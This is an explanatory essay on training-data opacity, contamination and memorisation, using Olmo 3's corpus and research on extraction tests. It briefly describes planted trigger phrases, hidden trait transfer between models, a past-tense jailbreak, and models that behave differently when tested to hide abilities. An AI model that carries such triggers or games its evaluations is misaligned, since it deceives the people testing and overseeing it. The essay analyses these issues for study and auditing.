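# Using language models without knowledge of their training data: contamination, memorisation and transparency

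## What training data is and who can see it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that continues text. A developer makes one by running a training procedure over an enormous body of text, called the training data. Nearly everything the model can do, from answering a question in French to fixing a bug, comes from that text. Most organisations that use language models did not train them and have never seen the data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 95 publications on the subject and calls the life cycle of training data opaque. Whether a hospital or a bank can safely use a model without seeing its training data depends partly on how text gets into the model and who can see that text.

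### Tokens, weights and probabilities

A model handles text in small pieces called tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Many current models have a list of 100,000 or more possible tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. A good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over a dozen words after "My favourite colour is". To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

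The probabilities depend on the weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that the training procedure adjusts. For a text of n tokens, the procedure computes a loss:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token n | all earlier tokens)]

It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Lowering the loss on a text means raising the probability the model gives it. If a model gives each token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.5, the sentence has a probability of 0.5^10, about one in a thousand. If training raises each token's probability to 0.9, the sentence's probability rises to about 0.35. Researchers who try to infer from outside what a model was trained on mostly look for raised probabilities like these.

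A model's weights are far too small to hold a copy of all its training text. The smaller version of Olmo 3, a model family that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025, has 7 billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the model's pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes, about 1,700 times the size of the weights. The weights may retain a few passages word for word, but most text has only a diffuse influence on them, and nobody can get a list of sources by inspecting them.

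### Pretraining and post-training

Olmo 3 is one of the few models with published figures for every stage of training, though it is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement defines a fully open model as one whose training data, code and weights are all public, and Olmo 3 meets that standard.

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-weight model, while the 32-billion-weight model stopped at 5.5 trillion. Two shorter rounds followed. The first, which the team calls midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy on maths, code and question-answering. The second used 50 or 100 billion tokens to get the model used to long documents. These totals are modest for the field. Alibaba's Qwen 3 used about six times as many tokens, and *Nemotron-CC*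 (Su, Kong and colleagues) gives 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1.

A model that has only been pretrained may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. The Olmo 3 team trained the reasoning version of its model first on 2.27 million example answers, then on 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then by reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. In that last stage, the model produces its own answers, and a checking program or another model scores them.

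Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts 45 billion post-training tokens for the Olmo 3 family, under one per cent of the pretraining figure. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model from the company Hugging Face, it counts 37.5 billion post-training tokens and 11.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Post-training has a disproportionately large effect. The best score the researchers could get from SmolLM3 on grade-school maths problems rose from 58.4 per cent before post-training to 82.8 per cent after it. The post-training data included questions made from that test's own training set, which may account for some of the gain.

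### Where the text comes from

Three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining text consists of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
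| Web pages on maths | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Where the third column exceeds the second, the team repeated text. Code, for example, was repeated about three times. The team also repeated the web pages it rated highest, up to seven times. A model is more likely to memorise text that appears several times in its training data, so a list of sources omits important information if it doesn't include the repeats.

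Training data also comes from other sources. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier Ai2 corpus, lists public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) examines the statement OpenAI published under a Californian disclosure law. The statement lists public internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also run their own web crawlers. Orr points out that outsiders do not know how those crawlers choose pages or what the licensed collections contain.

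User conversations appear mainly in post-training data. More than 80,000 of the prompts paired with example answers in Olmo 3's training data come from WildChat, a public set of logs of people talking to ChatGPT. Such logs contain whatever people typed. In an intermediate set of 57,819 chat samples, the Olmo 3 team found 1,284 appearances of the role-play character Natsuki and 1,243 of another, Monika, and reduced each to ten appearances.

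Post-training has traditionally used examples written by people, and Olmo 3 uses some, such as prompts from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. But for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team kept these prompts and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generate the answers.

### Text written by other models

That substitution is now common. In Olmo 3's midtraining, about 57 billion of the 100 billion tokens are labelled "synthetic". A few billion of those come from templates, but other models wrote or rewrote much of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 rewrote web pages on maths, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced worked reasoning. For the 200,000 preference pairs used in post-training, a large Qwen3 model wrote the better answers and a very small one wrote the worse answers.

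When a fully open model is trained on the output of closed models, the habits it learns from that output can be traced only as far as those models. Ai2 publishes the text that GPT-4.1 produced, but why GPT-4.1 produced it depends on GPT-4.1's own training data, which OpenAI does not publish. Alibaba does not publish Qwen 3's pretraining data either. These closed models may in turn have learned from the output of others.

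Ettinger and colleagues filtered mentions of other developers and Chinese political values out of the borrowed reasoning. Before training the larger model, they also removed answers that gave the assistant an identity other than Olmo. A reader can spot such problems, but some traits can pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them. The training data also contains unlabelled model-written text. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, so some unknown share of the later ones must be chatbot output.

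### Who can see what

How much a person can learn about a model's training data depends on their access, which in most cases falls into one of four levels. Someone who sees only the model's outputs can ask it questions and read the answers. Someone with token probabilities can also compute the loss above for any suspect text. Someone with the weights can also study the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text) and train the model further. Someone with the training data can search it directly.

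| | Outputs | Token probabilities | Weights and activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer of a closed model | Yes | Sometimes, for the likeliest tokens | No | No |
| Deployer of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Outside auditor of a closed model | Yes | By agreement | By agreement | Rarely |
| Public, using a closed model | Yes | Rarely | No | No |

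An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so auditors and the public have the same access to it as the deployer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, warns that open weights do not mean open data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases, 27 of which were open-weight but not fully open. Of those 27 releases, 23 stated the size of their pretraining data, but none gave an adequate breakdown by subject area. A deployer can therefore usually learn how much text a model was trained on, but has little chance of learning what that text was.

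### What a developer knows about its own corpus

A developer has the files but knows only part of what they contain, so the "Yes" in the table's top right corner needs qualifying. The first reason is the amount of text. At 250 words a minute, and three quarters of a word per token, one person reading day and night would need more than 30,000 years to read 5.93 trillion tokens.

Developers therefore leave the selection to programs. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English, which left 38.7 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The rule-based step cost about $11,300 in computing, or roughly one dollar for every 22 million documents, which is too little to pay for much judgement about each one. Apart from a blocklist for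 spam and adult sites, hardly any of these rules have to do with whether a page is true, private or dangerous.

The finer filters make mistakes, and Ettinger and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics with a small classifier trained on labels from other language models. On a test sample of 20,000 documents, the classifier found 57.5 per cent of the adult content and assigned the rest to other topics, so there is no exact figure for how much adult material the corpus holds.

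To filter personal data out of the PDFs, the team used one language model to check the first page of each document and another to classify the document type from the first 5,000 characters. Rules based on the results removed 4.9 per cent of the documents. Both checks could miss a bank account number on page six. The report lists no step aimed at personal data in web pages, which make up most of the corpus.

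A third reason is that developers adopt whole collections from others. The dataset card for Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* holds the documents for only two of the six sources and refers readers elsewhere for the rest, mostly to other groups' repositories. The arXiv papers came from one collection, which had taken them from another. Developers also inherit the defects in these collections. When the Ai2 team searched its midtraining data for questions from the tests it planned to use, it found a complete copy of GSM8K, a standard set of maths problems. It traced much of the overall overlap to existing datasets it had adopted. The first version of its search tool had missed another test entirely because of a processing error. A company that buys a licensed collection faces the same difficulty, and if its data is closed, outsiders cannot catch the defects it overlooks.

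Publishing the training data still helps a great deal. Anyone with enough storage can check whether a particular sentence is in Olmo 3's corpus (strictly, in a reconstruction of what the training run sampled), how much each source contributed, when the crawl ended and how many documents each rule removed. But nobody, including Ai2, can do more than estimate, using another imperfect classifier, how many private addresses the corpus contains, what share of its pages chatbots wrote or what share of its statements are false. People can search only for things they think to look for, and even a complete inventory would not show what the model learned from the data.

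### Four worries

This raises four concerns. The first is privacy, because billions of web pages almost certainly include private information about people who never agreed to its use, and a model may repeat some of it to a stranger. The second is that the pages also include test questions, so a model chosen for its high score may be recalling answers rather than showing the ability the deployer wanted. The third is harmful content, which includes illegal material, instructions for dangerous things and text planted to change how the model behaves. The fourth is unwanted learned behaviour. An inventory of the corpus helps least with this concern, because a model can learn unintended behaviour from text that nobody would have thought to remove.

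## The argument that safe deployment requires knowing the training data

Some people conclude from worries like these that an organisation cannot safely deploy a model without knowing what text it was trained on. The argument has three premises.

1. What a model holds and how it behaves come from its training data.
2. Testing the finished model cannot rule out the dangers that result.
3. Knowing the training data would let someone rule those dangers out, or at least reduce them.

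Therefore, deploying a model without that knowledge is not safe.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. A clinic might reduce the danger in other ways, such as having a doctor check every letter the model drafts or running a filter that blocks phone numbers. The argument needs a further premise that no such measure would reduce the danger to an acceptable level. The words "or at least reduce" are also a problem, because many things reduce a danger without being required for safety. Removing those words would make the conclusion easier to reach but premise 3 much harder to believe.

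Few writers state the whole argument this directly, though parts of it are common. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists a lack of data transparency as a risk, and calls information on how developers collected and prepared the data "necessary to understand model behavior and suitability". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further, arguing that "opacity is itself a hazard" in safety-critical fields, so AI safety researchers should release their datasets at the outset for others to audit continuously.

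### Three ways of knowing a dataset

The most direct way to know a model's training data is to have the files, and a weaker way is to have a description of them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the range between the two into levels and matches each level to the purposes it can serve. A description is enough to learn whether a developer took steps to keep test questions out of the data. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their name needs a way to check whether a particular text is in the data. An auditor who wants to check that the data represent some group of customers needs a large random sample or the whole set.

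The most demanding way to know the training data is to be able to predict how it will change a model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is possible. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on 8,747 examples that people and language models had screened for any link to Ronald Reagan. The model named Reagan as its favourite leader in 9.4 per cent of answers before this training and in 98.4 per cent afterwards. Neither a keyword search nor a reading of the data by GPT-4o had indicated that this would happen.

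The researchers' own method did better. They ran the examples through the original model, averaged its internal activations, and added that average to the activations while the model answered the test question. For Reagan, this predicted a rise to 22 per cent, which was in the right direction but far too small. For a similar dataset about pandas, it predicted 25.8 per cent and the true figure was 30. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8 to 83 per cent, but training cut the figure to 3.4. The researchers reported the best result over a range of settings, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. A developer could read all 8,747 Reagan examples and still not know how training on them would change the model.

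### Who has to know, and what counts as safe

The argument also leaves open who must know the training data. Patients take medicines without reading the trial data, because a regulator has read it. If it is enough for some competent and honest party to know the training data, a hospital could rely on the developer or an auditor. If the hospital itself must know it, nearly every current deployment fails the requirement, including most deployments of open-weight models.

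Publishing training data goes further than showing it to an auditor, and can itself do harm. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) warns that disclosing a training set that contains private data may expose developers and researchers to serious legal and ethical risks. A person whose medical history is in a corpus has good reason to want an auditor, but not the public, to find it. Developers also object that publication would reveal trade secrets.

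Not all advocates of disclosure claim that safety requires it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that without seeing the data, privacy watchdogs can't assess whether developers used sensitive material and copyright holders can't verify that companies respected their wishes. Their argument is mainly about holding developers to account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats transparency as a foundation for accountability, but one that often needs separate verification to work. A person could accept both claims and still think that a bank can safely use a model whose training data it has never seen.

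"Safe" is just as ambiguous. It may mean safe for one narrow use, such as sorting letters, or for anything a member of the public might try. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, points out that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though he notes reports that its makers exaggerated this. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best.

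"Safe" can mean that the risk is low, or that someone has good reason to believe it is low. A model can be harmless even if nobody is able to know that it is. Not knowing the training data cannot by itself make a model more dangerous, so the argument is more plausible if "not safe" means that the deployer lacks good reason to believe the risk is low.

### Premise 1: behaviour comes from the data

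*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gave an early and influential statement of this premise. It said that the characteristics of datasets "will fundamentally influence a model's behavior", and compared a biased dataset to a faulty capacitor whose effects spread through a whole circuit. Its examples included three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. They were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but had error rates as high as 33 per cent on darker-skinned women.

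Data is not the only cause, however. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stress that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm. These models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, and one can tell little from a list of the prompts about which answers earned a high score. Some harms have nothing to do with training. For example, a customer-service assistant with web access could look up a stranger's address and read it out even if the address was never in the corpus.

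A defender of the argument can reply that the data only has to be one necessary cause. Whatever algorithm is used, a model can't recite an unpublished phone number that was never in its training data, except by chance. This reply works well for specific content but less well for general tendencies. For example, a habit of cutting corners on programming tasks may come from a carelessly written scoring program rather than from any text a developer collected.

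The experiments most directly relevant to premise 1 involve training the same model more than once and changing only the data. Wang and colleagues did this in the Reagan experiment. When they trained the model on ordinary data instead, its preference for Reagan stayed about the same. Tests for memorised text are also relevant because they show which contents a model took from its corpus.

### Premise 2: testing cannot rule out the dangers

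A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, so no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries and read outputs cannot guarantee anything from a finite number of queries without further assumptions. Such auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss failures that typical test sets don't cover, such as a hidden response to a planted phrase.

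Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, give more specific reasons why audits of finished models cannot find every bias. Auditors often score outputs with automatic tools that are themselves biased. One popular toxicity detector rated sentences as more toxic merely for mentioning certain minorities. Auditors also have to decide in advance which groups to check, and studies have mostly started from categories protected under American law, so they could miss severe prejudice against a caste or a regional minority.

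The obvious response is that nobody needs a guarantee. Suppose a deployer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.0003. The deployer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. This test requires no knowledge of the training data, and people accept many other products on similar evidence.

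Cen and Alur come close to this position. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car. They argue that a meaningful audit requires at least access to the finished model, because only the finished model shows how the system will behave. In their view, training data alone is typically not enough, and access to the full training process is often unnecessary. But they don't consider queries always sufficient, since auditors can't learn from them what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues report that Google made a blunter claim, about source code rather than training data, when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021. Google said that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

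Durán argues that a person is justified in believing the output of an algorithm whose workings nobody can see if the algorithm is reliable. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm and includes comparison with real cases, the track record of the methods used and the judgement of experts. He does not think a good test score is enough. One program sorted 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy, but he denies that this gave anyone grounds to believe that a person was a criminal. He also counts sound practices for collecting and curating data as one of many signs of reliability, so the data still matters on his account.

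The calculation with 10,000 prompts has limits too. It holds only while future prompts resemble the sample, and someone who has planted a trigger phrase in the training data will not choose prompts at random. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would also mean 300 failures in a million queries, which is a lot if each one is a wrong dose. And a model may behave differently when it is being tested. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats this last problem formally. Tests set a lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit unless the model cooperates. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability being tested. Trying harder to elicit the ability from such a model doesn't help, though a better evaluator may.

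Casper and colleagues argue mostly against testing outputs alone, and much of their remedy is access to weights and activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. Output tests can only collect examples. If the auditor could show that the model's activations contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence, though Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect. Their argument is compatible with the view that a deployer needs the weights but not the training data.

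Many failures come to light after release, and these also support premise 2. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people often discover unexpected capabilities and tendencies only once a system is in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure. Researchers have got past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. But a deployer could take this as a reason to watch the model closely in use rather than to study its training data. Evidence that bears more directly on the argument comes from trials in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it, some with the training data and some without.

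### Premise 3: knowing the data would help

Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In it, the dataset's makers would explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses to avoid. They wrote mainly for people who make or choose datasets, which leaves out a company that buys access to a finished model. They also acknowledged that a datasheet does not verify a dataset's contents and that a dataset's makers cannot foresee every use. Even so, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would require a datasheet for every training dataset admitted to an organisation's registry.

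Bender and colleagues went further, recommending that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget can cover thoroughly. They wanted to avoid "documentation debt", where a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Taken strictly, their recommendation would rule out a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, unless labels from error-prone classifiers count as thorough documentation.

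According to Casper and colleagues, access to data and other background information gives auditors clues about where problems may lie, helps them design better tests, and lets them trace a failure to its source. All of these uses combine the data with tests of the model.

The trouble with premise 3 is that what a model learns can differ from what its dataset contains. The Reagan examples passed every inspection. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that one model can pass on a trait to another through plain sequences of numbers, provided both started from the same or a very similar model. Shen and colleagues argue that a perfectly representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can correct for a skewed dataset by giving some examples more weight during training.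 Orr adds that a list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why anyone chose them.

But some dangers are much easier to see in the training data than others. A search can find a test question in the corpus, and the deployer then knows to distrust the model's score on that test. If a person's bank details are absent, the model cannot have memorised them. But a search works badly for finding harmless-looking text that changes the model's behaviour.

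For those cases, it may help more to know where the text came from than what it contains. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and their data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits also pass through ordinary sentences that one model has paraphrased, even when the sentences contradict those traits. It proposes that developers record which model produced the data and test that model for unwanted traits. This doesn't require reading any training examples, but a developer that buys its data from others may not have the records.

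Premise 3 therefore needs different evidence from the other two: searches of open corpora that find real problems, attempts to predict behaviour from data before training, and audits that show how much faster or better people work when they have the data.

### Three thought experiments

Suppose that two models, A and B, give identical answers on every test run so far, but only A's training data is documented. If the documentation shows that the test questions were not in A's corpus, A's high score is evidence of ability, while B's might come from recall. So documentation can change what a test result means. It can also reveal a problem, such as a collection in which other researchers have found planted text. That would make A look worse, although B might well have been trained on the same collection.

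Now suppose the two models would give identical answers to every possible prompt, so that no prompt could lead to harm from only one of them. Someone might still prefer A because the people in its data consented, or because they plan to train it further and hidden differences might then emerge. But if neither model is changed, it is hard to see how A could be safer to use. Real testers are always in the first situation, so the argument depends heavily on premise 2.

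In the second thought experiment, a developer publishes every file of its corpus, but no person or program can make sense of the text, so everyone has the data and hardly anyone can say what it is about. People can still count duplicates, search for an exact string, and train a small model without half the files to see what changes, which tells them something about the data's effects. Real open corpora are less extreme, since people can read any page they like and leave the rest to programs. Anyone who relies on a language model to read the rest needs some reason to trust it, and may know nothing about its training data either.

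Finally, suppose an insurance company has used a model to sort letters for five years. The model can only output one of twelve department names, and staff have checked thousands of its decisions. Then the developer destroys the training data and every record of it. If safe deployment always requires knowing the training data, the company must now stop using the model, and no amount of further testing could justify starting again. Many people would find that hard to accept, because the model's weights have not changed and it still cannot output a memorised address.

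However, the record covers only that job. If the company turned the same model into a public chatbot, it would learn little from five years of sorted letters about what the model might say. Even in the post room, a phrase planted in the training data could make the model send certain claims to the wrong department, and random checks might never include one of those claims. If staff noticed the pattern, they could stop using the model, but nobody could trace the fault to the text that caused it.

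## Memorisation and how it is measured

Training data affects a model's output most simply when the model stores a passage and later repeats it. A model that recites a stranger's medical history, the answers to an exam or three pages of a novel has probably done this. Researchers can detect some stored passages without seeing the training data, because the model assigns them unusually high probabilities. But the tests are easy to misread, and some published claims have been too strong.

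### Storing a text and reproducing it

A model has memorised a training text if it gives that text a higher probability than the text's general predictability explains. Predictability matters because a good model also gives high probabilities to much text it has never seen. For example, it will continue "one, two, three, four" with "five" whatever documents were in its corpus. Memorisation is a property of the weights, so a model can have memorised a text without ever outputting it.

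Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a memorised text word for word, or nearly so. Successful extraction shows that the model has memorised the text, but it may also have memorised other texts that nobody manages to extract.

Repeating a training text is not always extraction, because the model might have produced the same words without having trained on them. In a deliberately extreme example from *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an earlier Ai2 model, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model copied both kinds equally often because each passage was in the prompt.

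In one method from earlier research, a program searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence. If the prompt is shorter than the sentence, the sentence counts as memorised. With Meta's Llama 2 13B, the search found a shorter prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Meta trained the model. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

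### The standard test

To test for memorisation, researchers usually take 100 tokens from a text that is, or may be, in the training data. They prompt the model with the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure both in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words, enough to make an accidental match unlikely.

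In the simplest form of the test, the software picks the most likely token every time, so the result is either a match or no match. This loses a lot of information. A passage fails if the model's first choice is wrong for just one of the 50 tokens, even if the right token was a close second.

A finer version calculates the probability of the true continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

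P(continuation) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × p(token 50 | prompt, tokens 1 to 49)

Nobody has to generate any text for this. Software runs the true passage through the model once and reads off the probability of each token, so the tester needs access to token probabilities. The product shrinks quickly:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts needed, on average |
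|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | About 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | About 200 |
| 0.5 | 9 in 10^16 | About 10^15 |
| 0.3 | 7 in 10^27 | About 10^26 |

The passage in the bottom row has a probability of 7 in 10^27, so no one could get it by prompting the model repeatedly. The model may still have memorised it. A page of prose could continue in so many ways that this probability may be far higher than the model would assign to a similar passage it had never seen. To find out, the researcher has to measure the probabilities the model assigns to similar unseen passages.

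### Comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues call this a matched comparison. The tester collects passages that can't have been in the training data, usually because someone wrote them after training ended. These controls should resemble the suspect text in source, format and length. The tester then scores the controls and the suspect text with the same model and procedure, and calculates

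p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the suspect text) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls.

Suppose a newspaper suspects that a model has memorised one of its articles. The newspaper scores that article and 99 similar ones it published after the model's training ended. Two of the 99 score at least as high as the suspected article, so p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the model had never seen the suspected article, it would be like the other 99 and equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it would have a 3 per cent chance of ranking in the top three.

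The newspaper has to choose its cut-off in advance. It can claim memorisation at a cut-off of 0.05 but not at 0.01. With 99 controls, p can't fall below 0.01 however high the suspect text scores, so a newspaper that wanted a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would need at least 999 controls.

A p-value of 0.03 means that an unseen article would do at least this well 3 per cent of the time, not that there is a 3 per cent chance that the model hasn't memorised the article. If the newspaper ran 1,000 unseen articles through the test with a cut-off of 0.03, it should expect about 30 false alarms.

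Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and always picked its most likely next token. When they asked for only ten more tokens, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages exactly. It also completed 1.84 per cent of the controls, a false-positive rate about a quarter of the rate for the training passages. A researcher who tested only the training passages would have attributed all 7.54 per cent to memorisation.

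When asked for 50 tokens, the model completed only 0.74 per cent of the training passages and one control passage, which turned out to be in the training data too. A 50-token match was therefore rarer than a shorter one, but much more reliable evidence that a passage was in the training data.

The longer test also found more memorisation than the shorter one when the team used probabilities instead of a simple match. To keep false positives rare, they needed a probability threshold of 0.95 for ten-token continuations, but only about 9 in a million for 50-token ones. With false positives held to about 0.1 per cent, they could attribute the completion of 2.64 per cent of training passages to memorisation using 50 tokens, compared with 1.06 per cent using ten.

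For whole books, the team used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data included Books3, a collection of pirated books. They paired each of four books in Books3 with a book by the same author published after the model's training cutoff. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, was *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first removed quotations from older works, because *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very likely seen. They then scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both books and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold.

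The thresholds ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21. A passage with a probability of 0.3 per token would count as memorised under the lowest threshold but not under the highest. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage met the threshold.

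A threshold based on a single control book may be too low, since another book might have contained a more predictable passage. However, the results don't depend much on the exact threshold. When the team made each threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 per cent of the three books, respectively, still passed.

Much of this text could never come out in practice. For a passage with a probability of 10^-21, a person would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Within 100,000 attempts, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* could be expected to appear word for word, or 18.7 per cent if a few errors were allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and someone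 could realistically get the model to produce it. A deployer who worries about what customers will see should care mostly about how much text can realistically be extracted, although further training can bring out text that was hard to extract before.

The comparison is reliable only if the controls are suitable. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so anyone testing a model on Holmes has to use other writers' mysteries and should say so. The tester also has to know that the controls were not in the training data. The team could check this for OLMo 2, but for a closed model they would have to rely on publication dates and the developer's stated cutoff date for the training data.

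### What makes memorisation likelier

The causes of memorisation are hard to learn from an ordinary model. It may have memorised a sentence because the sentence appeared 50 times in the training data or because it was easy to learn. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Hubble* by randomly choosing which texts to include in a model's training data and how many times.

The researchers trained eight main models, which had 1 or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and corpus size, they trained one model on the plain text and another on the same text with extra passages inserted. These passages included book extracts, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each passage a number of appearances between 0 and 256, in most cases 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. They first removed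 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions, so that stray copies wouldn't add to the counts. The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one.

More copies led to more memorisation. A single copy of the questions in 100 billion tokens was enough to raise models' scores on three of the inserted tests. The larger models memorised more than the smaller ones from the same number of copies, and needed fewer copies to begin memorising.

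Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted text less on nearly every task than models trained on 100 billion, although both saw the same insertions. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that developers dilute sensitive text with more training data, in addition to removing duplicates. Dilution should work best for text that appears a fixed number of times, such as a password posted once. It should help less with a famous speech, because a crawl five times as large will probably contain more copies of it. Developers who collect more text also often train bigger models on it, which increases memorisation again.

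The team studied timing by training six more models of 1 billion weights, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The finished model showed no sign of memorising texts inserted in the first quarter, but tests on copies saved during training showed that it had learned some of them and then forgotten them. The model memorised more when the texts were inserted in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training. If larger models behave the same way, developers should be especially careful with midtraining and post-training data, since it comes last.

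With the number of copies held equal, the smaller models showed no noticeable difference in how easily they memorised extracts from popular and obscure books, and the larger models showed only a slight one. The team had expected popular books to be easier to memorise because other web pages discuss them. Commercial models do seem to memorise famous books more, probably because the web contains more copies of them.

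Even the largest Hubble model is small by commercial standards. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 30 times as many tokens, so the exact number of copies that matters will differ. But the experiments show that it would help a deployer judge the risk to know how many tokens the corpus contains, how often a particular text appears and at what stage of training. These facts are equally important, but developers often publish the first and rarely the other two.

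### Why a failed test doesn't show absence

When a text fails the matched comparison, it means only that this procedure found no evidence of memorisation. A different prompt or scoring method might have found some. Cooper and colleagues' guarantee limits how often the test wrongly reports memorisation, but not how often it misses it.

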